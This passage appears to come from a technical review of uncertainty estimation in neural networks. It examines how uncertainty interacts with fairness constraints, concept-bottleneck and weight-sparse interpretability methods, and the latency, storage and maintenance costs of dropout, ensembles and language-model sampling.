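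Kuzucu and colleagues also applied the measure to COMPAS, the dataset on reoffending that Chouldechova studied. Their network was about equally accurate for black and white defendants (70% and 68%), but its aleatoric uncertainty was 1.46 times as high for black defendants and its epistemic uncertainty 1.55 times as high. The dataset contains more black defendants (3,175 against 2,103), so a simple lack of examples does not explain the epistemic ratio. Kuzucu and colleagues suggest that biased labels could be one cause, citing evidence that crowdsourced labels for criminal activity are biased against certain groups, but they did not test this explanation.

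Overconfidence is another possible cause. The aleatoric uncertainty for white defendants, 0.158, implies an average confidence of at least 84%, far above the accuracy of 68%. For black defendants, the average confidence was at least 77% and the accuracy was 70%. So the network was overconfident about both groups, and its lower uncertainty about white defendants did not mean that its predictions for them were more accurate. In this case, the usual measures had already revealed a problem, since the false positive rate was 34% for black defendants and 10% for white ones.

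A difference in average uncertainty between groups is therefore more useful as a warning sign than as something to eliminate. If one group's behaviour really is harder to predict, a well-calibrated network should have higher uncertainty for that group. Forcing the averages to match would make the network overconfident about that group or underconfident about the other.

As for capacity, the check on layer size described earlier suggests that a shortage of neurons did not cause such differences between groups.

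### How fairness constraints affect uncertainty

A fairness constraint can also make a model look more certain than it should. Panero and colleagues point out that adding a penalty for unfairness to the loss is likely to make the confidence intervals for the model's parameters artificially narrow.

The reason is easiest to see in a simple regression with one parameter for the effect of gender. Statisticians can estimate the uncertainty in this parameter with the bootstrap, fitting the model to many random samples drawn from the data and measuring how much the estimates vary. Suppose the estimates average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If a fairness penalty halves each of them, they average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A 95% interval would run from about 0.3 to 0.7 instead of from about 0.6 to 1.4. The new interval is half as wide although the data contain no more information,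 and it excludes the original estimate of 1.0.

A penalty in a neural network might have a similar effect on an ensemble. If it pulls every member towards the same restricted set of answers, the members will disagree less, and engineers could mistake their agreement for evidence that their predictions are accurate. This is only an analogy, because Panero and colleagues studied regression models. Engineers could test it by comparing the members' disagreement with their errors before and after adding the penalty.

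Panero and colleagues also divide the uncertainty of a prediction into four sources: noise in the outcome, estimation of the model's parameters, choice of model, and the particular sample of data. They apply the same division to the measured unfairness, because a model that meets a fairness limit on one sample may exceed it on another. A deep ensemble covers only some of this uncertainty, since its members usually share the same architecture and training data.

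For this reason, they criticize corrections applied after training, such as separate thresholds. Such corrections treat the model as a black box, so they can't account for the uncertainty from choosing and fitting it, and they need tuning, which adds uncertainty. The ensembles of Schweighofer and colleagues are a small example. Separate thresholds reduced the average parity gap between men and women from 0.194 to 0.176, but the standard deviation of the gap across five runs rose from 0.004 to 0.011, making the gap harder to predict for any one system.

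Panero and colleagues recommend building fairness into training and then measuring how much the results vary. Their procedure splits a random sample of the data into a training part and a validation part. It then draws further random samples from the training part, fits a fair model to each, and records each model's accuracy and unfairness on the validation part. Repeating the whole procedure shows how often it would produce a model that exceeds the limit on unfairness. They suggest a score that penalises models above the limit much more heavily than models below it, because a model that is too unfair may be illegal to use.

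This procedure is practical for regression models, which take little time to fit, but slow for neural networks. With 50 samples and 50 further samples from each, engineers would have to train 2,500 networks. The networks of Schweighofer and colleagues took about three hours each to train on a graphics processor, so the procedure would need roughly 7,500 processor hours for a single task and architecture.

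## What interpretability demands of a network

An interpretability requirement concerns how a network reaches its answers. Engineers can try to explain a trained network's computation, or restrict the computation before training so that people can follow it. Only the restriction can reduce the capacity available for other goals.

### Explaining a finished network

A post-hoc method leaves the network's weights unchanged, so its answers and accuracy stay the same. The method might highlight the pixels that most affected a detector's answer, or fit a simple formula to the detector's behaviour near one image. The premise that interpretability uses capacity is therefore false for these methods, as it was for temperature scaling.

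A post-hoc explanation may be wrong. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wei, Nair and colleagues, 2022) describes how such an explanation can differ from the model that makes the predictions. An unusual input can then look harmless in the explanation and still lead to a harmful output.

Post-hoc methods also depend on what the network has learned. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used a linear formula to read human-named concepts, such as wing colour, from the hidden values of an ordinary bird classifier. The formula got 9.3% of the concepts wrong, compared with about 3% for networks trained to predict the concepts.

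A model that is interpretable by design has no such gap, and this makes some safety checks much easier. Wei and colleagues search for the input on which a model departs furthest from a trusted reference, which in the simplest case is a constant. If the model is additive, meaning its score is a sum of separate functions, one for each input feature, engineers can find the highest score by maximising each function separately. With ten features that take 100 values each, this takes 1,000 evaluations instead of the 10²⁰ needed to try every combination.

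A decision tree also allows an exact answer. For ensembles of trees, Wei and colleagues compute bounds instead, and for neural networks they offer only general-purpose search.

### Predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck makes a network base every prediction on concepts that people have named. Koh and colleagues take an ordinary network, resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and train each unit to match its concept. The later layers compute the answer from these units alone. The networks use ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowed joints, to grade arthritis in knee x-rays, and 112 concepts to identify 200 species of birds.

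Users can also correct the concepts. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact, she can change that value, and the network recalculates the grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, the networks became substantially more accurate than ordinary ones.

Koh and colleagues trained the bottleneck in three ways. Independent training teaches the later layers from the true concepts, and sequential training teaches them from the concepts that the earlier layers predict. Joint training adjusts everything at once to minimise

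loss = answer loss + λ × concept loss

A small λ lets the concept units depart further from their labels when this improves the answer. The table compares these networks with three that have no concept bottleneck.

| Network | Error in arthritis grade (RMSE) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, independent training | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Bottleneck, sequential training | 0.418 | 24.3% |
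| Bottleneck, joint training | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Same layers, no concept training | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| No narrow layer | 0.443 | 17.3% |
| Concepts predicted alongside the answer | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, but it raised the error on birds by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points.

*Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (2022) attributes such losses to the size of the concept layer, which can have only as many dimensions as there are concepts. The results for birds do not fit this kind of capacity shortage. An ordinary network with the same 112-unit layer was almost as accurate as one without it, so the layer was wide enough. The most accurate network predicted the concepts alongside the species, rather than as a step towards predicting the species. The shared layers had room for both tasks, and learning the concepts helped.

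The loss of accuracy must come from requiring the same units to match the concepts and carry all the information the answer depends on. Small mistakes also add up, since a concept error of 3.4% means that almost four of the 112 concepts are wrong per photograph on average.

Joint training was the most accurate way to train the bottleneck on birds, possibly because the concept units can carry extra information. A network could give "bone spur" a score of 0.81 for one grade of arthritis and 0.84 for another, although a reader would interpret both scores the same way. Researchers call this leakage. Engineers can prevent it by passing on only a 0 or a 1 for each concept, but *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that accuracy then starts much lower. The paper instead penalises surplus information in the concept layer, and reports higher accuracy and a steadier response to corrections.

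### Extra dimensions without labels

Some concept lists leave out information that the task needs. Making the network larger cannot fix this, because its answer must depend only on the listed concepts. The usual remedy is to add unlabeled units that can carry other useful information.

*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) tested this with networks of equal capacity. The extra units restored accuracy to about the level of an ordinary network. The networks still predicted the concepts about as accurately as before, but correcting those concepts had little effect on the answers. A user would still see correct concepts, but the answer would depend largely on information outside them.

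Their own design represents each concept by two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the predicted probability p:

concept vector = p × v_present + (1 − p) × v_absent

If the network gives a concept a probability p of 0.1 but an expert knows it is present, the expert can set p to 1, which changes the whole vector. Training also makes such corrections at random, so the later layers learn to respond to them. On a CelebA task with only six concepts, accuracy was about five percentage points higher than for a network without concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues conclude that their design avoids the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

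Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, dispute this. The network computes both vectors from the image, so they can carry information unrelated to the concept. Debot and Marra treat them as a side channel, meaning any route to the answer that bypasses the named concepts. To measure how much a model relies on the side channel, they replace its contents with values that do not depend on the input and count how often the prediction stays the same.

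Models trained only for accuracy scored low on this measure, even on a task where the concepts contained all the information needed. Debot and Marra then added a penalty for predictions that change when the side channel is disabled. In a linear model that predicts whether a celebrity is young, the penalty reduced the best accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75% and shifted much of the weight from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair. The model had been relying on the side channel largely because the loss did not penalize it.

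On other tasks the trade-off was severe. If the correct answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is true, no weighted sum of the concepts can express the rule. A linear final layer therefore fails even if the network predicts both concepts perfectly. The model can still reach high accuracy if the side channel supplies the missing combinations.

Debot and Marra found this pattern in a task that requires adding two handwritten digits. Models with a linear final stage were either accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both. After they improved how one model learned logical rules, it came close to perfect on both measures. The linear models do lack capacity, but they lack it in the final stage, which engineers keep simple so that people can read it, so enlarging the layers that recognise the concepts would not help.

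Accuracy alone may not show how much a model relies on its side channel. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), removing up to 55% of the concepts left accuracy almost unchanged. But with only 10% dropout on the side channel during training, the predictions no longer depended mainly on the concepts once about 40% of them had been removed.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

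Another approach restricts the network's connections but lets it choose its own concepts. Ordinary networks are hard to interpret partly because features share dimensions. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to reduce this sharing by training small language models in which most weights are zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

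They trained the models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept a smaller share as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do the task at a fixed loss with everything else frozen at its average value. They measured a circuit's size by counting its connections. At a similar overall loss, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models.

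The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark and another records its type. An attention head, a component that copies information from earlier in the text, then carries the type to the end of the string.

People may not understand a circuit even if it is small, so Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a model's mistakes. The model tracked nested lists by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text. They reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and the model did fail on long lists. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

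With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the model less capable. When Gao and colleagues widened the model and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, both capability and interpretability improved. A wider model has more possible positions for each nonzero weight, and the choice of positions itself stores information. Specifying the positions of one million nonzero weights takes about 4.7 bits per weight if there are ten million positions and about 11.4 if there are one billion.

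This is some of the best evidence for the capacity argument, because the conflict eased as the network grew. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in the sparse models, some concepts were spread over several neurons.

The measure of capability is also a negative log-likelihood, which depends on both accuracy and the quality of the model's probabilities, so the results do not show whether sparsity affects calibration differently from accuracy.

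Later work supports the claim about readability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people could interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in dense models.

### Uncertain concepts

An ordinary concept bottleneck gives each concept a single probability. A probabilistic bottleneck, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023, represents each concept as a distribution and propagates this uncertainty to the final prediction. *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026) reports that a concept's uncertainty rose when something hid the relevant part of the image, and that higher uncertainty was associated with lower accuracy.

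However, *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) shows examples in which the same method reported low uncertainty for concepts that were hard to see. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found that when the network could not recognise a concept, its learned vectors for "present" and "absent" were almost identical. A user who corrected that concept would then hardly change the network's answer, even though unrecognised concepts are where correction is most needed.

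Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, also model how concepts depend on one another. Their network predicts a score for each concept, together with the variances and covariances of the scores. When a user corrects one concept, the others move with it:

new mean of B = old mean of B + (covariance of A and B / variance of A) × change in A

Suppose the scores for the concepts "mainly yellow" and "yellow crown" each have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8. For one bird, the network gives "mainly yellow" a score of −1 and "yellow crown" a score of 0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5. If the user's correction raises the "mainly yellow" score to 1, the "yellow crown" score rises by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.83. The variance of the "yellow crown" score falls from 1 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

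Vandenhirtz and colleagues report that this makes corrections significantly more effective. The same covariances improve both uncertainty estimation and the use of the concepts. However, the method requires more outputs. With 112 concepts, the network must predict 6,328 variances and covariances for each image, although a simpler version learns one set for the whole dataset.

Correcting a network's uncertainty values can help even when its wrong concept values are not corrected directly. *ReCBM* (2026) describes a network that adjusts its concepts according to how reliable each one is. The researchers deliberately made some concepts wrong but certain, and others right but uncertain. They then corrected only the uncertainty values, and the network's performance on both the concepts and the task improved. In practice, engineers would not know which uncertainty values to correct.

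Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful comparison covering both accuracy and uncertainty. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, they added the same estimators to text classifiers with and without a concept bottleneck. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy, then the rank correlation between uncertainty and mistakes. A higher correlation means that uncertainty is a better guide to which answers are wrong.

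| Network and estimator | Restaurant reviews | Hate speech | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, temperature scaling | 70.8%, 0.098 | 74.1%, 0.112 | 90.1%, 0.124 |
| Ordinary, dropout | 70.2%, 0.185 | 73.8%, 0.178 | 89.8%, 0.198 |
| Ordinary, ensemble | 71.1%, 0.201 | 74.5%, 0.195 | 90.3%, 0.215 |
| Bottleneck alone | 70.4%, 0.121 | 73.2%, 0.145 | 90.6%, 0.238 |
| Bottleneck, dropout | 70.1%, 0.168 | 73.0%, 0.162 | 90.3%, 0.261 |
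| Bottleneck, ensemble | 71.0%, 0.189 | 74.2%, 0.184 | 90.9%, 0.274 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 70.6%, 0.156 | 73.6%, 0.171 | 90.5%, 0.252 |

Temperature scaling does not change any answers, so its row also gives the accuracy of the ordinary network. If interpretability and uncertainty estimation competed for capacity, an estimator should reduce accuracy more in a network that already has a bottleneck, but dropout lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.3 points with a bottleneck and by 0.3 to 0.6 points without one. Ensembles raised accuracy in both cases, slightly more with the bottleneck.

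The differences are small enough that some may be due to chance, and all the correlations are weak. The correlations measure only whether uncertainty ranks the mistakes correctly, not whether it is calibrated. The table also does not measure how strongly the answers respond to the concepts.

### Several explanations for one answer

An ensemble can produce as many explanations as it has members, and these may disagree even when the answers do not. Suppose three networks detect pedestrians from two concepts, "head visible" and "legs visible", which almost always occur together in the training data. Each network adds up the concepts using its own weights:

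| | Weight for head | Weight for legs | Score, both visible | Score, only head visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Network B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Network C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

For a pedestrian in full view, all three networks give a score of 2, so the ensemble's estimated epistemic uncertainty is zero. But network A relies only on the head and network B only on the legs. Averaging the explanations would give the head and legs equal importance, which is true of neither A nor B. If a parked car hides the pedestrian's legs, the scores become 2, 0 and 1. Comparing the explanations therefore shows a weakness that appears in the predictions only on an unusual input.

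How hard an ensemble is to interpret depends on what it averages. An average of large decision trees or neural networks has no short formula, but an average of linear scores is also a linear score, so the ensemble above still has one exact formula with weights of 1 and 1.

Mukherjee and colleagues keep the reasoning readable by limiting variation to the concept predictions. Five small sets of weights added to one shared language model each predict every concept, and a single linear layer computes the answer from the average concept values. The lowest and highest predictions for each concept form an interval. Suppose the score for a restaurant is 2 × good food − 1 × noise, and the intervals are 0.6 to 0.8 for food and 0.1 to 0.7 for noise. The lowest possible score is 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5 and the highest is 1.6 − 0.1 = 1.5. Noise accounts for 0.6 of this range and food for 0.4, so readers can see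 exactly how much of the uncertainty comes from each concept.

A separate output learns to predict how much human annotators disagree about each concept, as they might over the sentence "The waiter was efficient, I suppose." On restaurant reviews, its predictions had a correlation of 0.742 with actual disagreement, compared with 0.298 for an ordinary bottleneck. Some advantage is unsurprising because the output was trained on annotators' disagreement. Accuracy was 68.2%, about two points below the ordinary bottleneck. This version used DistilBERT, the smallest of the language models Mukherjee and colleagues tried, which may account for part of the difference.

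Explanations of trained networks can be unstable too. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty Aware* (2023) argues that a method that explains a network through concepts should also estimate how reliable the explanation is. Such a method is applied after training, so it would use none of the network's capacity, unlike a probabilistic bottleneck, which requires retraining.

### Uncertainty as a form of transparency

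*Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2021) argues that the goals of uncertainty estimation and interpretability overlap. An explanation describes why a model gave an answer, but people also need to judge whether the model has learned enough to answer at all. On this view, adding an error bar makes a system more transparent even if its computation remains unreadable.

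Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a breast cancer diagnosis system that refers a patient to a doctor whenever it estimates a probability above 0.05 that its prediction is wrong. If the system is underconfident, it wastes the doctor's time on cases it would have got right. If it is overconfident, patients may receive unnecessary treatment or miss treatment they need. Bhatt and colleagues therefore make calibration a precondition, since a badly calibrated estimate misinforms people about the model.

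How uncertainty is presented also matters. Because breast cancer is common, 95% intervals for its stage might include early cancer for many healthy patients, and doctors could then ignore the system. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that a narrower range covering the middle half of the predicted values might work better. Showing a different range doesn't use any of the network's capacity.

Calibrated uncertainty cannot replace an explanation, because it gives no reasons. Bhatt and colleagues present it as a complement to explanation and describe CLUE, a method that explains a model's uncertainty by identifying the input features responsible for it. People can then check whether those reasons make sense. Engineers might change the camera if glare makes a detector uncertain about a pedestrian, or collect more images if the cause is the pedestrian's lion costume.

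### Interpretability, uncertainty and fairness in one model

In *Uncertainty-aware predictive modeling for fair data-driven decisions*, Kaiser, Kern and Rügamer (2022) try to combine interpretable structure, uncertainty estimation and fair decisions in one model. Their example is job-seeker profiling, in which an employment agency predicts who will stay unemployed for a long time and offers those people support.

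The model predicts a whole distribution for the length of unemployment. For each parameter of the distribution, such as the mean or the variance, it computes

parameter = h(f_A(A) + f_X(X))

Here A contains sensitive features, such as gender and citizenship, and X contains everything else. The function h keeps the result in a valid range, for instance by making a variance positive. The function f_X can be a neural network, but f_A is simple enough to read directly, so engineers can see how each sensitive feature affects both the prediction and its uncertainty. The indirect effects of sensitive features are harder to see, because features in X, such as employment history, may be related to citizenship.

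Kaiser and colleagues fitted the model to German administrative records. The table gives the estimates for each group when all other features are zero. The last column is the variance divided by the square of the mean, which measures spread relative to the predicted length.

| Group | Mean | Variance | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| German men | 0.87 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| German women | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.01 |
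| Non-German men | 1.42 | 2.74 | 1.36 |
| Non-German women | 1.50 | 2.99 | 1.33 |

The model predicts longer unemployment for non-Germans, and its predictions for them are also more uncertain, even relative to the longer times. Reporting only the mean would hide this difference in uncertainty. However, the variance covers only aleatoric uncertainty and depends on the assumption that unemployment times follow a gamma distribution.

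Kaiser and colleagues made f_X linear too, because earlier work had found that more flexible methods performed about equally well on this task. The model therefore has no hidden layers for the three goals to share, so the example does not test whether they compete inside a neural network. A linear model may be the better solution for a task like this one, since engineers give up little accuracy by choosing a model they can interpret.

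To turn predictions into decisions, Kaiser and colleagues let the model abstain. With a threshold of 0.3, it would classify people as low risk if their probability of long-term unemployment is below 0.3 and as high risk if it is above 0.7. Everyone else would go to a caseworker. When the model had to classify everyone, it was least accurate for non-German women. As it referred more people to caseworkers, overall accuracy rose and the groups' accuracies moved somewhat closer together.

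But the model was much better at recognising people who would soon find work than those who would not. The automatic decisions could therefore be highly accurate and still miss many of the people the programme is meant to help. Kaiser and colleagues see abstention as a way to pass more of these people to experienced caseworkers, which works only if the agency employs enough such caseworkers.

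## Latency, storage and system complexity

An uncertainty estimator can leave a network's capacity unchanged and still be too slow, too large or too complicated to use. Latency is the time between an input and the system's answer. Storage is the memory that the weights and other saved data take up. System complexity is the design, testing and maintenance work that a component adds. If engineers have fixed limits on these, they may have to shrink the network to make room for an estimator, which would reduce the network's capacity.

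### How the costs grow

Suppose a network has W weights and takes time t to process one input. If all runs follow one another on the same processor, the costs are roughly as follows:

| Design | Weights to store | Time per input |
|---|---|---|
| One network with a variance output | slightly more than W | slightly more than t |
| T dropout passes | W | T × t |
| Ensemble of M networks | M × W | M × t |

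Sicking and colleagues give the same rules. A variance output adds little storage because it reuses the hidden layers. If the last hidden layer produces 2,048 values, one variance output needs 2,049 extra parameters, or about 8 kilobytes at four bytes each. The rule for ensembles assumes that the members are complete, separate networks. Designs whose members share layers, such as MIMO, need much less storage.

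### A network with limits of 100 ms and 250 MB

For example, a car might use a network with 25 million four-byte weights, which occupies 100 MB and takes 20 ms to process an image. The car's designers might allow a total of 100 ms per image and 250 MB for the network and its uncertainty estimate.

| Design | Storage | Time | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance output | about 100 MB | about 20 ms | Yes |
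| Twenty dropout passes | 100 MB | 400 ms | No, too slow |
| Five dropout passes | 100 MB | 100 ms | Barely |
| Five full-size members | 500 MB | 100 ms | No, too large |
| Two full-size members | 200 MB | 40 ms | Yes |
| Five half-size members | 250 MB | about 50 ms | Barely |

To fit five members into 250 MB, engineers have to cut each one to 12.5 million weights. The storage limit therefore also limits capacity, because each member has to do the whole task with half the weights. Chirkova and colleagues found that whether five such members predict better than one full-size network depends on the original network's size.

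Engineers can also store each weight in two bytes instead of four, which brings five full-size members down to 250 MB without removing any weights. This may reduce capacity only slightly, since the language models of Morris and colleagues memorised almost as much with 16-bit numbers as with 32-bit ones. However, those models used 16-bit numbers during training, and rounding the weights after training could do more damage.

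If the 250 MB limit applies only to working memory, engineers could keep the members on a disk and load them one at a time. But reading 100 MB at one gigabyte per second takes 100 ms, so loading a single member would use the whole time budget.

With dropout, the network can stay at full size, but the latency limit allows only five passes, and five values give only a rough estimate of spread.

### Ways to save time

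Parallel hardware can reduce latency without reducing computation. Five ensemble members on five processors could finish in about 20 ms, but they would still need 500 MB and about five times the energy of one network. Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, quote Gal and Ghahramani's claim that dropout passes can run in parallel and so take no longer than one pass, but object that devices with limited resources may not be able to do this. Similarly, running an ensemble in parallel saves time only if the device has enough memory for all its members at once.

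Last-layer sampling applies dropout only near the end of the network. If the early layers take 19 ms and the last ones 1 ms, the network can compute the early layers once and repeat the last ones twenty times. This takes 19 + 20 × 1 = 39 ms, well within the limit. But all twenty predictions start from the same features, so their spread can't reflect uncertainty about those features. For example, if the early layers wrongly encode an inflatable figure as a person, that error affects all twenty predictions.

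Sicking and colleagues mention that sampling can also be avoided by approximating how the mean and variance of the random values change from layer to layer. They also point out that an estimator need not run as often as the network. The car in the example processes an image every 100 ms and has 80 ms left over each time, enough for four dropout passes. It could spread twenty passes on one image over five intervals, but the uncertainty estimate would then be half a second old, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in that time.

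In distillation, engineers train an ensemble and then train a single network, the student, to reproduce the ensemble's averaged predictions. Afterwards they need only the student, which has the storage and latency of one network. Training takes more computation than for the ensemble alone, because they train the student in addition to the five ensemble members.

A student network that learns only the ensemble's average prediction loses the members' disagreement, which signals epistemic uncertainty. Engineers can give the student an extra output that predicts this disagreement. However, the members mostly agree on their own training images, so the student may have no examples of strong disagreement to learn from unless engineers also train it on unfamiliar images. Distillation also raises again the question of whether one network has enough capacity, since it must now learn both the predictions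 and the uncertainty that several networks produced together.

### Measured costs

Kirchhof and colleagues recorded the computing resources used by the methods in the URL benchmark. The table shows some of their results for two types of image network. Times are per image, and the two networks ran on different graphics processors.

| Method | ResNet-50, parameters (millions) | ResNet-50, time | ViT, parameters (millions) | ViT, time |
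|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 25.6 | 3.7 ms | 38.9 | 2.8 ms |
| Loss prediction | 29.8 | 3.7 ms | 41.5 | 2.6 ms |
| SNGP | 28.7 | 3.7 ms | 42.0 | 2.9 ms |
| Ten output layers on one network | 46.0 | 3.7 ms | 44.0 | 2.5 ms |
| Ten dropout passes | 25.6 | 13.1 ms | 38.9 | 9.6 ms |

Several methods predict uncertainty with a separate three-layer head, which adds 4.2 million parameters to the ResNet or 2.6 million to the ViT. This is far more than a variance output alone would add, but it would increase the size of the 100 MB ResNet by only about 17 MB. On the ResNet, no single-pass method added more than 0.1 ms of latency.

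Kirchhof and colleagues describe the figures as rough indicators, partly because other traffic on the storage network may have affected them. In the ViT results, some methods appear faster than the plain classifier even though they do extra work, so differences of a few tenths of a millisecond there are probably noise.

Ten dropout passes took only about 3.5 times as long as one on the ResNet, because the measured time also includes loading the image and saving the result. The scaling rule still holds for the passes themselves. If loading and saving take F ms and each pass takes P ms, then F + P = 3.7 and F + 10P = 13.1, so each pass takes about 1.0 ms and loading and saving take about 2.7 ms. In a system that spends little time on loading and saving, ten passes would take closer to ten times as long as one.

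The version with ten output layers is a smaller substitute for an ensemble. It has 46 million parameters, while ten complete ResNets would need 256 million. But all ten outputs are computed from the same features, and Havasi and colleagues found that outputs of this kind gave almost identical predictions.

The number of parameters can also understate how much memory a method needs while running. HET-XL, which predicts how errors in different features vary together, added only 8.3 million parameters to the ResNet, but Kirchhof and colleagues had to run it on a different type of graphics processor because of its memory use.

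Ni and colleagues compared the costs of twelve uncertainty methods with those of a plain network for recognising dog breeds. Eight of the twelve, including their own method, DAPPr, matched the plain network's inference time of 52 seconds. (Inference means running the trained network.) The exceptions, and the differences in training, show where the costs can arise:

| Method | Graphics memory | One training pass through the data | Inference |
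|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 12.3 GB | 36 s | 52 s |
| DAPPr | 12.3 GB | 37 s | 52 s |
| KL-PN | 26.4 GB | 86 s | 52 s |
| DUQ | 27.3 GB | 248 s | 52 s |
| PostNet | 12.4 GB | 106 s | 96 s |
| DAEDL | 12.3 GB | 37 s | 264 s |

DUQ took almost seven times as long to train as the plain network but ran just as fast, so it adds time only when engineers train or retrain the network. DAEDL trained as quickly as most of the others but took five times as long to process new inputs.

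DAEDL and the plain network both have 22.7 million parameters, so comparing their parameter counts would not reveal this delay. DAEDL is probably slower because it has to compare each input with Gaussian distributions fitted after training. Such distributions can also take up a lot of storage. For 2,048 features, one full table of variances and covariances has about 4.2 million entries. A method that kept a separate table for each of the 120 dog breeds would store about 500 million numbers, over twenty times the number of weights in the network.

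Inference times may differ slightly despite the identical measurements of 52 seconds. The plain network completed a training pass in 36 seconds, even though training takes more work per image than inference. The 52 seconds must therefore cover more images or include a lot of fixed time, such as loading data. The comparison also leaves out dropout and ensembles, the methods that most clearly require extra computation.

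More computation doesn't guarantee a better result. In Ni and colleagues' test on bird species, a plain network was 47.2% accurate, ten dropout passes reached 40.4%, and an ensemble of ten networks reached 52.6%. A single network trained with DAPPr reached 56.0%, and its confidence better indicated which answers were right. On CIFAR100, however, the ensemble was 4.6 points more accurate than the single DAPPr network.

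All these times come from desktop or data-centre graphics processors. A vehicle's computer usually has less spare memory and power, and it has to process each image as it arrives, whereas a test on a server can process many at once. The ratios between methods could therefore be quite different in a car. A server may have idle units that can run extra dropout passes in parallel, while a small processor that is already busy would have to run them one after another.

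### Repeated sampling in language models

A large language model with 7 billion weights of two bytes each occupies 14 GB, so an ensemble of five complete copies would occupy 70 GB. Engineers can avoid most of this extra storage by keeping one shared copy of the model and a small set of extra weights for each member, but each member still requires its own computation.

A common way to estimate a language model's uncertainty without an ensemble is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and check how often the answers agree. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires another pass through the network. Ten answers of 300 tokens each require 3,000 generated tokens instead of 300. The model processes the question only once, so the total computation rises less than tenfold, and the increase is smaller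 when the question is long and the answers are short.

A server can generate the ten answers in parallel, which limits the delay but takes memory and computing time from other users. The system also has to compare the answers by meaning, because two of them can mean the same thing in different words. A model that outputs its own confidence, as in the work of Damani and colleagues, needs only a few extra tokens.

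Ni and colleagues' results for Mistral-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, suggest that extra passes can bring almost no benefit. When they fine-tuned it to answer multiple-choice science questions, accuracy was 88.06% with ordinary training and 88.07% with dropout at inference. The ECE was 0.113 in both cases, so the dropout passes must have produced nearly identical outputs. An ensemble reduced the ECE to 0.089, and DAPPr reduced it to 0.031 with one pass through a single network.

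### Building, testing and maintaining an estimator

The standard methods need few code changes. According to Sicking and colleagues, dropout needs a slight change to the network, an ensemble needs a loop around the training code, and a variance output needs a different loss. DAPPr's loss takes about ten lines of code. Methods that need new layers or specially labelled training data are harder to build and create more technical debt, which is the future maintenance work that a design choice creates.

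Special labels are a continuing expense. If an output learns to predict how much human annotators disagree, every new batch of training data needs labels from several people. Complicated methods can also fail on larger problems. Ni and colleagues left DAEDL and another method, F-EDL, out of their ImageNet comparison because both produced invalid numbers.

Neural networks are harder to maintain than ordinary software because engineers can't replace one part and assume that the rest will behave as before. Sicking and colleagues cite Sculley and colleagues' principle that "changing anything changes everything". If engineers retrain a detector on new images, they have to choose a new temperature for temperature scaling, recompute any feature statistics and check every abstention threshold. With an ensemble, they also have to retrain all the members.

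An uncertainty estimate also has to reach the parts of the system that use it. In a self-driving car, one network may detect a pedestrian, another work out the person's position, and a third predict where the person will go. Each has to pass on its uncertainty in a format the next component accepts. For a supplier's closed component that accepts no uncertainty values, Sicking and colleagues suggest sending the values around it and adding a safety margin. They also recommend testing what happens when a component receives an impossible value, such as a negative variance.

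Random outputs make testing harder. Suppose the dropout predictions for one image have a standard deviation of 0.2. The average of twenty forward passes then has a standard deviation of 0.2 / √20 ≈ 0.045 between runs. If the true average is 0.52 and the car brakes above 0.5, about one run in three will fall below the threshold, so the same test will sometimes pass and sometimes fail.

Engineers can make the test repeatable by fixing the seed, the number that determines the sequence of random choices. But the test then covers only one sequence, and the car may use others on the road. Fixed masks, as in Masksembles, avoid this problem because the car uses the same masks the engineers tested.

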